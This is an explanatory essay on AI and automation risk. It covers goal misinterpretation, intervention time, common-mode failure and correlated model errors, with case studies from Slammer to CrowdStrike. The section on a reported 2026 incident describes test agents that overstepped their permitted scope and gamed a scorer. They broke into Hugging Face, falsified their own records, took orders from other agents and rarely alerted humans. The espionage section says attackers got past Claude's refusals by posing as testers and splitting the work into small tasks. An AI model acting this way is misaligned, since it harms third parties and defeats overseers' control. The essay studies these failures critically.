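Many people doubt that a very capable machine could misunderstand a wish as badly as the monkey's paw. They say a machine clever enough to outwit people would surely see that the father wants his son alive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise argued that a program couldn't subvert human society to reach goals people had set for it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for them.

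Russell answered Brooks in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He agrees that the machine may well know about the problems. But if its goal leaves out the things people are about to lose, their loss doesn't count against the plan. He compares the machine to a self-driving car, which accepts any address as its destination and wouldn't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 if it became a better driver.

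Knowing what someone meant is different from being inclined to act on it. A salesman on commission may know that a customer wants a cheap kettle and sell her the expensive one anyway. He understands her as well as an honest salesman would, and may even need to understand her better.

Russell's answer works for a machine that pursues a fixed goal and nothing else. He calls this the standard model of AI, but not every AI system necessarily fits it. Language models are less like the literal-minded genie because they infer what people mean far better than older programs did. If the student whose program printed zeroes showed it to a chatbot today, the chatbot would very probably put his lines in the right order. It also wouldn't suggest killing a relative to someone who asked how to raise £200. The old stories are now a poor guide to what will go wrong with many everyday orders.

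Brooks's side is also right that understanding matters. A machine can't act on a wish it doesn't understand, so a system disposed to do what people mean will get safer as it understands them better. But this depends on the system having that disposition, and training for a score may produce a different one.

Today's models often write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought that people can read. The agent that copied the original software first wrote that there might be "a grading integrity issue", then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." It went ahead after correctly describing the problem, though philosophers may doubt that such a text amounts to real knowledge.

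### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff had spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

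The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. Each had to attack a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attacker got in. According to METR, the agents were clearly told to use only this weakness and that any other approach would fail. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, on isolated computers without internet access. It ran the agents without some of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

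Many of the tasks had no solution. METR reports the test designers' estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets could not be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved. Most of the trouble started with these 198, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among them.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July some of them reached the internet, and one began leaving messages for other agents in a shared store of software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another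 organisation and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the targets. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they looked for a way to make a flag obtained by cheating look legitimate. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

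METR's account is based partly on a sample of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. An AI tool sorted their written reasons and found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check this sorting closely. OpenAI also describes agents that continued the attack because of the scorer they expected, but it puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver, and in both accounts the agents wanted to pass the test.

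The agents attacked a real company to satisfy a check that existed only in their reasoning. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. This goes further than the problem Wiener worried about, a machine that pursues the wrong score.

### What the agents wrote about their limits

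METR read the agents' reasoning in samples of 10 to 30 records and found that agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was not intended. It found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings are evidence against Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task".

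A small minority of agents held back. OpenAI quotes one that wrote of the attack, "clearly unethical. We won't." METR counted 533 agents that were active on the message board around the time of the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in. In its search, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

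Agents also falsified records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries, all apparently small experiments. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to hide from people, though it can't rule out that it missed some.

METR's figures need some caution because its staff had over a thousand very long records and little time, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR says these agents made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably. It also didn't study how training had produced the behaviour, so the account of rewarded cheating relies on OpenAI's own review. The central facts are less doubtful, since METR and OpenAI both report that the attacking agents went outside their task and broke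 into a real company.

OpenAI took a long time to find out. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, eleven days after the agents had reached the internet, an alarm went off at OpenAI because of what agents were doing to the company's own systems. OpenAI connected this with the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity took down the shared software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. People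 had thus seen several parts of the problem without connecting them. OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It believes the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI traced agents' use of improvised message boards back to May. METR also mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents.

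### Did the agents only follow instructions?

If "instructions" means the program, the agents followed them, as every working computer does. They would also have followed the program if they had stayed inside their test, so obedience in this sense did not protect Hugging Face.

If "instructions" means the orders that people gave, the agents broke them. They had permission to use only one weakness in one practice target. Most of them were still trying to complete their task, but that doesn't mean they followed their orders. A courier told to deliver a parcel without speeding disobeys if he speeds, even if the parcel arrives. Some agents gave up on the task. METR describes agents with little working time left that volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail, because the results might help the others cheat.

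Many agents did follow instructions from one another. In one example from OpenAI, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and wrote that it should not. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that authorisation had arrived and carried on. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, which may be why they accepted such orders so readily. This was obedience of a sort, but no person had given the order, and OpenAI itself refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

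The instruction argument fails whether or not training counts as an instruction, as it did for the robot with a murderer's program. The defender's best remaining option is to say that it does count. If OpenAI's scores rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by any means that worked, then people had in effect told the agents to do so, and the agents obeyed. OpenAI's findings about training make this plausible. But then people can tell a machine to do something they never wanted and have expressly forbidden. If rewards don't count as instructions, then nobody told the agents to get round obstacles that way.

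The agents' training had rewarded results more reliably than staying within limits, and an impossible task then left them with no permitted way to get the result. Neither of the two film computers in the Brookings essay closely resembles them. The agents ignored the part of their orders about the permitted weakness, so they weren't following those orders to the letter. Most of them were trying to get a good mark in a test that people had set them, so they weren't rebelling like Skynet either.

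People could have done much to prevent this. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. That supports those who blame the setup and the people who chose it. But a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once can still expect trouble from a tendency a hundred times weaker. In July, a message from a single agent started the board that 1,200 agents went on to use.

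## What changes when a machine acts faster than people can intervene?

OpenAI could have shut its agents down before they attacked Hugging Face, but its staff did not know the attack was coming. Wiener described this problem in 1960. He argued that people control things by feedback, meaning they watch what a thing does and correct it when it goes wrong. An off switch therefore does not help if people learn too late that they needed to use it.

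He compared people who have the power to stop a machine but can't follow what it is doing to a man with locomotor ataxia. A man with paralysed legs can't stand because his legs won't move. A man with ataxia may have good muscles and motor nerves, but he can't stand either, because his body doesn't tell him what position it is in.

In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is out. The broom keeps going, and the boy is about to drown when the master comes back. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The boy knows something is wrong but can't stop the broom in time. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory can stop his machines whenever he likes, but they run on a program for maximum production. He may be bankrupt, with a huge stock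 of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Neither the broom nor the bottle factory is clever. Wiener wrote that machines can outdo people at a task "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence", because within a limited range they act much faster and more precisely. His warning therefore applies to very simple programs. It also applies to a factory that makes bottles at an ordinary pace, if the news reaches the owner slowly enough. Wiener noted that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is slower.

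### How much harm comes before the stop?

Intervention time is the time people need to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and stop it. A simple formula gives the harm a machine does in that time:

harm before the stop = actions per second × share of actions that do harm × harm per harmful action × intervention time

Suppose it takes ten minutes to stop either a clerk or a machine. The clerk acts once a minute and makes a harmful mistake once in 100 actions, so in ten minutes he makes an average of 10 × 1/100 = 0.1 harmful mistakes. The machine acts 1,000 times a second and makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 actions, so in ten minutes it acts 600,000 times and makes an average of 600,000 × 1/10,000 = 60 harmful mistakes. The machine's error rate is one-hundredth of the clerk's, but it makes 600 times as many harmful mistakes before anyone stops it because it acts 60,000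 times as fast.

The machine's makers could bring it down to the clerk's 0.1 by reducing its mistakes to one in six million, or by keeping its accuracy the same and cutting the intervention time from ten minutes to one second.

In this comparison, the machine has done 600,000 pieces of work and the clerk only ten. If each had to address 600,000 letters, the machine would get 60 wrong and the clerk 6,000. The machine does less harm for a fixed amount of work, which is a good reason to use it. But it would make all of its mistakes within ten minutes, while the clerk would need more than a year, and somebody would probably notice his first few mistakes and correct him.

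It also matters whether people can undo the harm. The office can send a letter again, so stopping late does little harm. But if a gun fires ten rounds a second at whatever its program selects, and the person supervising it needs three seconds to see that it has selected a bus and switch it off, it will already have fired 30 rounds that can't be undone.

### Slammer

The formula only holds for a machine that works at a steady rate. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, can do much more damage because each copy also makes copies.

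The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 universal time on Saturday 25 January 2003. It entered computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had already published a fix. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) analyses the program, which was only 376 bytes long, about as much data as three or four lines of print. All it did was pick an internet address at random, send a copy of itself there, and pick another. Any vulnerable computer that received a copy began to do the same.

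Slammer spread quickly because it sent out copies without waiting for replies. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to connect to each computer before infecting it, and spent most of its time waiting for responses. Slammer fit into a single packet of data, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Moore and colleagues saw one computer send 26,000 a second, and estimated that infected computers averaged about 4,000 a second early on.

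CAIDA (2003), a group that measures internet traffic, estimated that the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, this lasted for about the first minute. At that rate, one infected computer would become 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds. The Code Red worm, which doubled every 37 minutes, would have needed about ten hours. Slammer soon slowed down because its own traffic clogged the networks, but it still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers, at least 75,000, within ten minutes.

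The Slammer worm contained no instructions to damage the computers it infected, but its traffic alone caused a good deal of harm. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington, had trouble with its data-entry terminals.

Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's packets, a quick response by ordinary standards. This relieved the networks, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable computer was already infected. In the first minute, stopping the worm 8.5 seconds earlier would have halved the number of infected computers. After the first ten minutes, whether the defenders took an hour or a day made almost no difference to that number.

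Slammer's author made two mistakes in the code that chose random addresses, so many copies could never reach large areas of the internet. The program ran the flawed code exactly as written, but there were so many copies that the mistakes protected hardly anyone.

### The flash crash

Whoever released Slammer meant it to spread, but nobody is known to have wanted the stock market crash that programs helped to cause on 6 May 2010. American share prices were already down more than 4% that afternoon. They then fell a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Schapiro (2010), who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of share trading, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index had lost 573 points in five minutes.

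The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets. According to the passage quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the trouble started at 2:32 p.m., when a large investor began a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Mother Jones identifies the investor as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the total volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

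If traders had exchanged 100,000 contracts in the last minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If the volume rose to 200,000, it would try to sell 18,000. This makes sense as long as high volume means that plenty of people want to buy. But that afternoon many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They bought contracts and soon sold them again, often to one another, so the volume rose although few buyers wanted to keep them. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the program responded to the higher volume by offering more contracts for sale. A person selling by hand would probably have hesitated when the price collapsed, but the program's user had set it to ignore the price.

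Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business doubted the official explanation. The figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* give some reason for caution. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while all the "fundamental" sellers together, roughly those who were not just trading back and forth, sold about 80,000 more than they bought. More than half of that selling therefore came from others. The program probably made the crash worse, but the market might have fallen sharply without it.

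### Knight Capital

The cause is much clearer in the case of Knight Capital, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reconstructs what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

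Knight used a program that received customers' orders and divided them into smaller ones, which it sent to the exchanges. The disaster developed as follows:

1. Knight stopped using one function of this program in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the part that counted how many shares the old function had already bought or sold. Without the counter, the function could not tell when an order was complete. Nobody tested it again.
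3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on its eight servers, and reused a signal that had once switched on the old function. A technician forgot one server, and nobody checked his work.
4. On 1 August seven servers handled customers' orders correctly. On the eighth, the signal switched on the old function, which kept sending orders to the exchanges without ever counting what it had already done.

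Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty code. From these, the program sent millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It averaged roughly 1,500 trades a second, and the eventual loss was more than $10 million for each minute the program ran.

Knight had warnings. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a very large holding build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy, and the account mixed trades from several sources. Staff could see that something was wrong but not where it came from.

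They also had no written guidance about when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they tried to repair the program while it was running. They made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, because those servers then began to run the old function too. They had noticed the problem quickly, but spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do while the program kept trading.

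People made every one of these mistakes, as a defender of the instruction argument can point out, and the SEC held Knight responsible. But the mistakes did far more damage because a fast program carried them out. An employee sending the unwanted orders by hand, one every ten seconds, would have sent only 270 in 45 minutes. As the SEC put it, speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The danger came from the people and the machine together, and Knight could have reduced it by changing either.

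### Price jumps that nobody can interrupt

At Knight, someone with a clear plan could have shut the system down after five minutes. Some market events end before anyone could react. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) found many extreme price changes in millisecond market data that lasted less than a second. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011, each shorter than one and a half seconds. Johnson and colleagues concluded that at such speeds the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which people can no longer intervene.

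Later studies cast doubt on the explanation that trading programs cause these jumps by reacting to each other. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that in at least 60% of cases a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted the times a price moved more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades and in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 526 cases in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, in 100 heavily traded stocks each year. The increase is partly due to one frantic day, 28 January 2021, which had 492. They think the usual cause is a brief shortage of offers to buy or sell. Traders cancel their standing offers, which leaves a gap, and the next large order moves the price across it.

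Henrichs and colleagues point out that it then doesn't matter whether a program or a person sends the order that sets off a price jump. This weakens the claim that machines have created a new kind of market behaviour, but people still can't intervene in time, because a jump that takes a second is over before anyone has understood it. They can only decide beforehand what should happen, for example by limiting how far a price may move.

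It is less clear how much these jumps matter. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of the prices had almost recovered after a single trade, but fewer than 40% recovered completely within the 100 trades they followed.

### Agents that spied for a government

The programs described so far each did one narrow thing very fast. An AI agent takes longer over each step, but it can choose steps to suit its target, so each step may do more harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which agents did most of the work. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

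The group used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude explored the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by how useful it was for spying.

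Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the hands-on work in the attacks. In one typical stretch, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. According to Anthropic's online summary, humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers kept a human in the loop, but the operator's role was to help the attack succeed, so this approval step did not protect the victims.

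At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, but Anthropic corrected it the next day. A single computer infected with the Slammer worm sent out copies far faster than these agents worked. Still, a human hacker can't take several useful steps every second, and certainly not against several targets at once.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that outsiders are sceptical about the share of work that Claude did. The 80-90% figure is Anthropic's estimate about its own product. Anthropic also admits that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. These checks slow an attack down, and speed is less useful when many of the results are false.

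Even so, the defenders worked far more slowly than the attackers. Anthropic took ten days to map the whole operation, banning accounts as it found them. The attackers had been at work before Anthropic noticed them, so the full intervention time was longer. In the Hugging Face case, eleven days passed before OpenAI's alarm went off. Two cases don't establish how quickly companies usually catch such agents, and companies may catch others in minutes without publishing a report. But in both cases, an agent taking one step a second could have taken more than 800,000 steps before the defenders finished those tasks.

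### Can automatic stops keep up?

Speed can also protect people. Wiener used the example of a driver who sees a wall and reacts too late. Many cars now brake automatically when their sensors detect an obstacle. At 25 metres a second, a car travels 37.5 metres before it begins to slow down if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to press the brake, but only 5 metres if an automatic system takes 0.2 seconds.

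A very fast machine with an equally fast stop can be safer than a slow person whom nobody is watching, which is a serious objection to the view that speed is dangerous in itself. The formula uses the number of actions that fit into the intervention time, not speed alone. A machine that acts 1,000 times a second fits 600,000 actions into ten minutes, but only ten into a hundredth of a second, as many as the clerk manages in ten minutes. If an automatic stop worked that quickly, the machine would do 0.001 harmful acts on average before it stopped, a hundred times fewer than the clerk.

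The flash crash offers some evidence that such stops work. At 2:45:28 p.m., CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, automatically halted trading in them for five seconds. According to FOW, selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause helped without anyone finding or fixing the program.

In testimony after the crash, CME Group pointed out that the E-Mini stopped falling at the pause, while share prices kept falling steeply on markets without such a mechanism. The exchange had an interest in praising its own system, and in a later statement CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar ones elsewhere. One afternoon also can't prove that the pause stopped the fall, since buyers might have returned anyway. But the E-Mini and share prices had moved almost together until the pause, so the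 exchange's explanation is plausible.

Automatic stops depend on people setting them correctly beforehand. American share markets already had a circuit breaker, a rule that halts all trading after a large enough fall. Schapiro told the Senate that the fall that afternoon, 9.16% from the previous day's close, was not enough to trigger it.

Stopping a machine in time also requires a way to tell trouble from normal activity. Knight's program would have been easy to catch because it sent out vastly more orders than its customers had placed, and a computer can compare the two numbers almost instantly. The SEC criticised Knight for having no such control. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could deal with worms as fast as Slammer, but they also noted that Slammer was unusually easy to filter because its packets all looked alike and used a channel that hardly anyone needed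 for important traffic. If it had spread through the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm.

The espionage campaign would have been harder to stop automatically, because each task looked legitimate on its own. Only the whole pattern revealed the attack, and a pattern takes time to appear. AI may help here too, since Anthropic used Claude to analyse the huge amount of data from its investigation, though that still took ten days.

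Stopping can also do harm. A mistaken five-second pause in trading does a market very little harm, but a warship may sink if its guns pause that long while a missile approaches. Weapon designers therefore have a reason to make automatic stops hard to trigger, and if they do, a mistaken attack may continue until a person notices it.

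## Does greater reliability make an automated system safer?

Engineers who can't stop a machine any sooner can try to make it go wrong less often. Most people would call the improved machine more reliable and expect it to be safer, taking reliability to mean accuracy. Reliability can also mean fidelity, which is how dependably a machine carries out its orders, whether they are right or wrong. Greater fidelity makes a system safer only if enough of its orders are right.

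Suppose a doctor means to order 10 milligrams from a hospital's drug-dispensing machine but types 100. A machine that reliably follows orders dispenses 100, while one that often jams might happen to spare the patient. Nobody would buy the second machine for that reason, because it also jams when doctors type the correct dose, and those patients don't get their drugs.

To compare the two effects, suppose that one order in 1,000 is wrong, that an old machine carries out 98% of its orders, and that a new one carries out 99.9%. Count the harm of a correct order that fails as 1, and the harm of a wrong order that succeeds as H. The average harm over 1,000 orders is:

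old machine: 999 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98 × H = 19.98 + 0.98H

new machine: 999 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.999 × H = 0.999 + 0.999H

The new machine does less harm as long as H is below 999. A missed dose can also kill, so H is probably far lower, and the hospital should buy the new machine.

A missile battery may be different. Suppose each enemy drone that gets through kills one person on average, a wrong order brings down an airliner with 300 people aboard, and one order in 100 is wrong. H is then 300, which is above the limit, now down to 99, so greater fidelity kills more people than it saves. Wicked orders count the same way as mistaken ones.

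Accuracy has no such drawback on the face of it. If a system makes fewer mistakes and nothing else changes, it does less harm.

### The record of driverless cars

Some of the best evidence that accuracy protects people comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 Waymo crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than people's.

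These figures come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies had to report even trivial scrapes by their automated cars, so the researchers had to make those crashes comparable with the ones reported by human drivers. They read the crash reports and counted only incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Other researchers might have judged some incidents differently. However, people fail to report about half of all crashes, so the human rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

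Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers did. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern brakes and airbags don't explain much of the difference. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. A company's figures about its own product deserve some suspicion, but Waymo's figure for injury crashes is very close to the IIHS figure.

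These results cover one company's cars on certain roads. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the 50 reportable crashes of Cruise's automated cars. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on city roads Waymo has already mapped.

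These robotaxis are much safer than the average driver, which is the comparison a city has to make when deciding whether to allow them, because its drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Electrek objects to the comparison because the average includes those people, and someone who would otherwise drive home sober and rested should expect a smaller benefit from a robotaxi.

CBT News notes that Waymo has also had several recent recalls. Unlike human drivers, cars that run the same program automatically share its flaws. A single flaw can therefore affect every car until it is repaired, although one repair can fix them all.

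### Fewer mistakes on average, more at once

Suppose 1,000 people do a dangerous job, each with a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day, and one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. On an average day, about 10 of them make a mistake. The chance that 30 or more do so on the same day is less than one in a million, and the chance that all 1,000 do is effectively zero.

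Their employer replaces them with 1,000 copies of one program. The program has a flaw, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that something triggers it in every copy.

| | 1,000 people | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given worker errs on a given day | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average number of mistakes per day | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that all 1,000 err on the same day | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

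The copies are ten times as accurate as the people, and on most days they make no mistakes. But each day there is a 0.1% chance that all of them fail, so the chance of this happening at least once in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%.

Over 1,000 days, the people make about 10,000 mistakes, or ten a day, while the copies make about 1,000, all on the same day. The copies are the better choice if only the total matters. But a hospital that can treat ten injured people every day can't treat 1,000 at once. Similarly, if 1,000 guards are watching a border, ten lapses leave 990 guards at their posts, but 1,000 simultaneous lapses leave the border unguarded.

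Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many units fail together because they share the same flaw. The calculation assumes that if one copy fails, all of them do, which requires a shared trigger as well as a shared flaw. If the program misreads a rare kind of road sign, a car that encounters one may crash while the other 999 drive on. But a software update or a particular date can trigger a flaw in every copy at once. In a war, an enemy who discovers the flaw may be able to supply the trigger.

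Weaker correlation reduces the danger, but it remains far greater than for the people. Suppose only a tenth of the program's failures come from a shared trigger and the rest happen to single copies by chance. The average is still one mistake a day, and the chance that all 1,000 fail together is still 1 in 10,000. The figure for the people is too low, since people who had the same training or hear the same false report may make the same mistake.

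For the same reason, a good driving record is weaker evidence about disasters than about ordinary crashes. Over 270 million miles, Waymo's cars have encountered pedestrians and junctions an enormous number of times. But the record includes only one test of a software update for each update Waymo has issued, however many cars were on the road.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many of them belonged to large organisations that provide important services.

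CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains how the faulty file was released. The company's protective program runs on customers' computers and regularly receives small files that describe suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike had tested this type of file in March and had since released four of them without trouble. On 19 July it released two more. An automatic checker should have rejected one of them, but a bug in the checker let it through. The protective program on each computer then tried to read a part of memory that it should not have read, and Windows crashed.

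CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by the afternoon of 29 July, ten days later.

The delivery system sent out the bad file as dependably as the good ones. Earlier successes also made CrowdStrike less careful. In its review, the company says it released the file because of the tests in March, its trust in the checker and the good results of the previous four releases, but none of these meant that the fifth and sixth files were sound.

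Macs and Linux machines didn't crash, nor did Windows computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes. CrowdStrike has since promised to send such files to a small group of machines first and to the rest in stages. Doing so wouldn't have fixed the faulty file, but it would have kept the file from reaching all the machines at once. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines, and the company had waited to see what happened, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

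### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A buyer who worries about common-mode failure can use programs from several companies, but this helps less than one might hope with language models, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. In a set of 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random picks among them would have agreed a third of the time. In another set, of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks.

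The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if the models came from different companies and had different designs. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this, since two good models may both answer a question correctly and both be marked wrong because the key is wrong.

Forecasts of real events are less open to that doubt. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

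Some users put a question to several models and take the majority's answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the correct models could easily be outvoted. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found similar failures on medical questions, where groups of three models sometimes all gave the same wrong answer, often with high confidence. A doctor who took their agreement as confirmation would be worse off than one who had not asked and was still unsure.

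To judge the risk of disaster, people need to know how often all the models fail at once, and they can't work this out from how often pairs of models fail together. Suppose models A, B and C each get two out of four questions wrong:

- In one case, A fails questions 1 and 2, B fails 1 and 3, and C fails 1 and 4. Each pair fails together once, and all three fail question 1.
- In another, A fails 1 and 2, B fails 1 and 3, and C fails 2 and 3. Each pair again fails together once, but no question defeats all three.

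Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and measures the difference. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems. A standard statistical model based on how pairs of models failed predicted 2.3%. Because there were just 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain, and Chen puts it between 3% and 8%.

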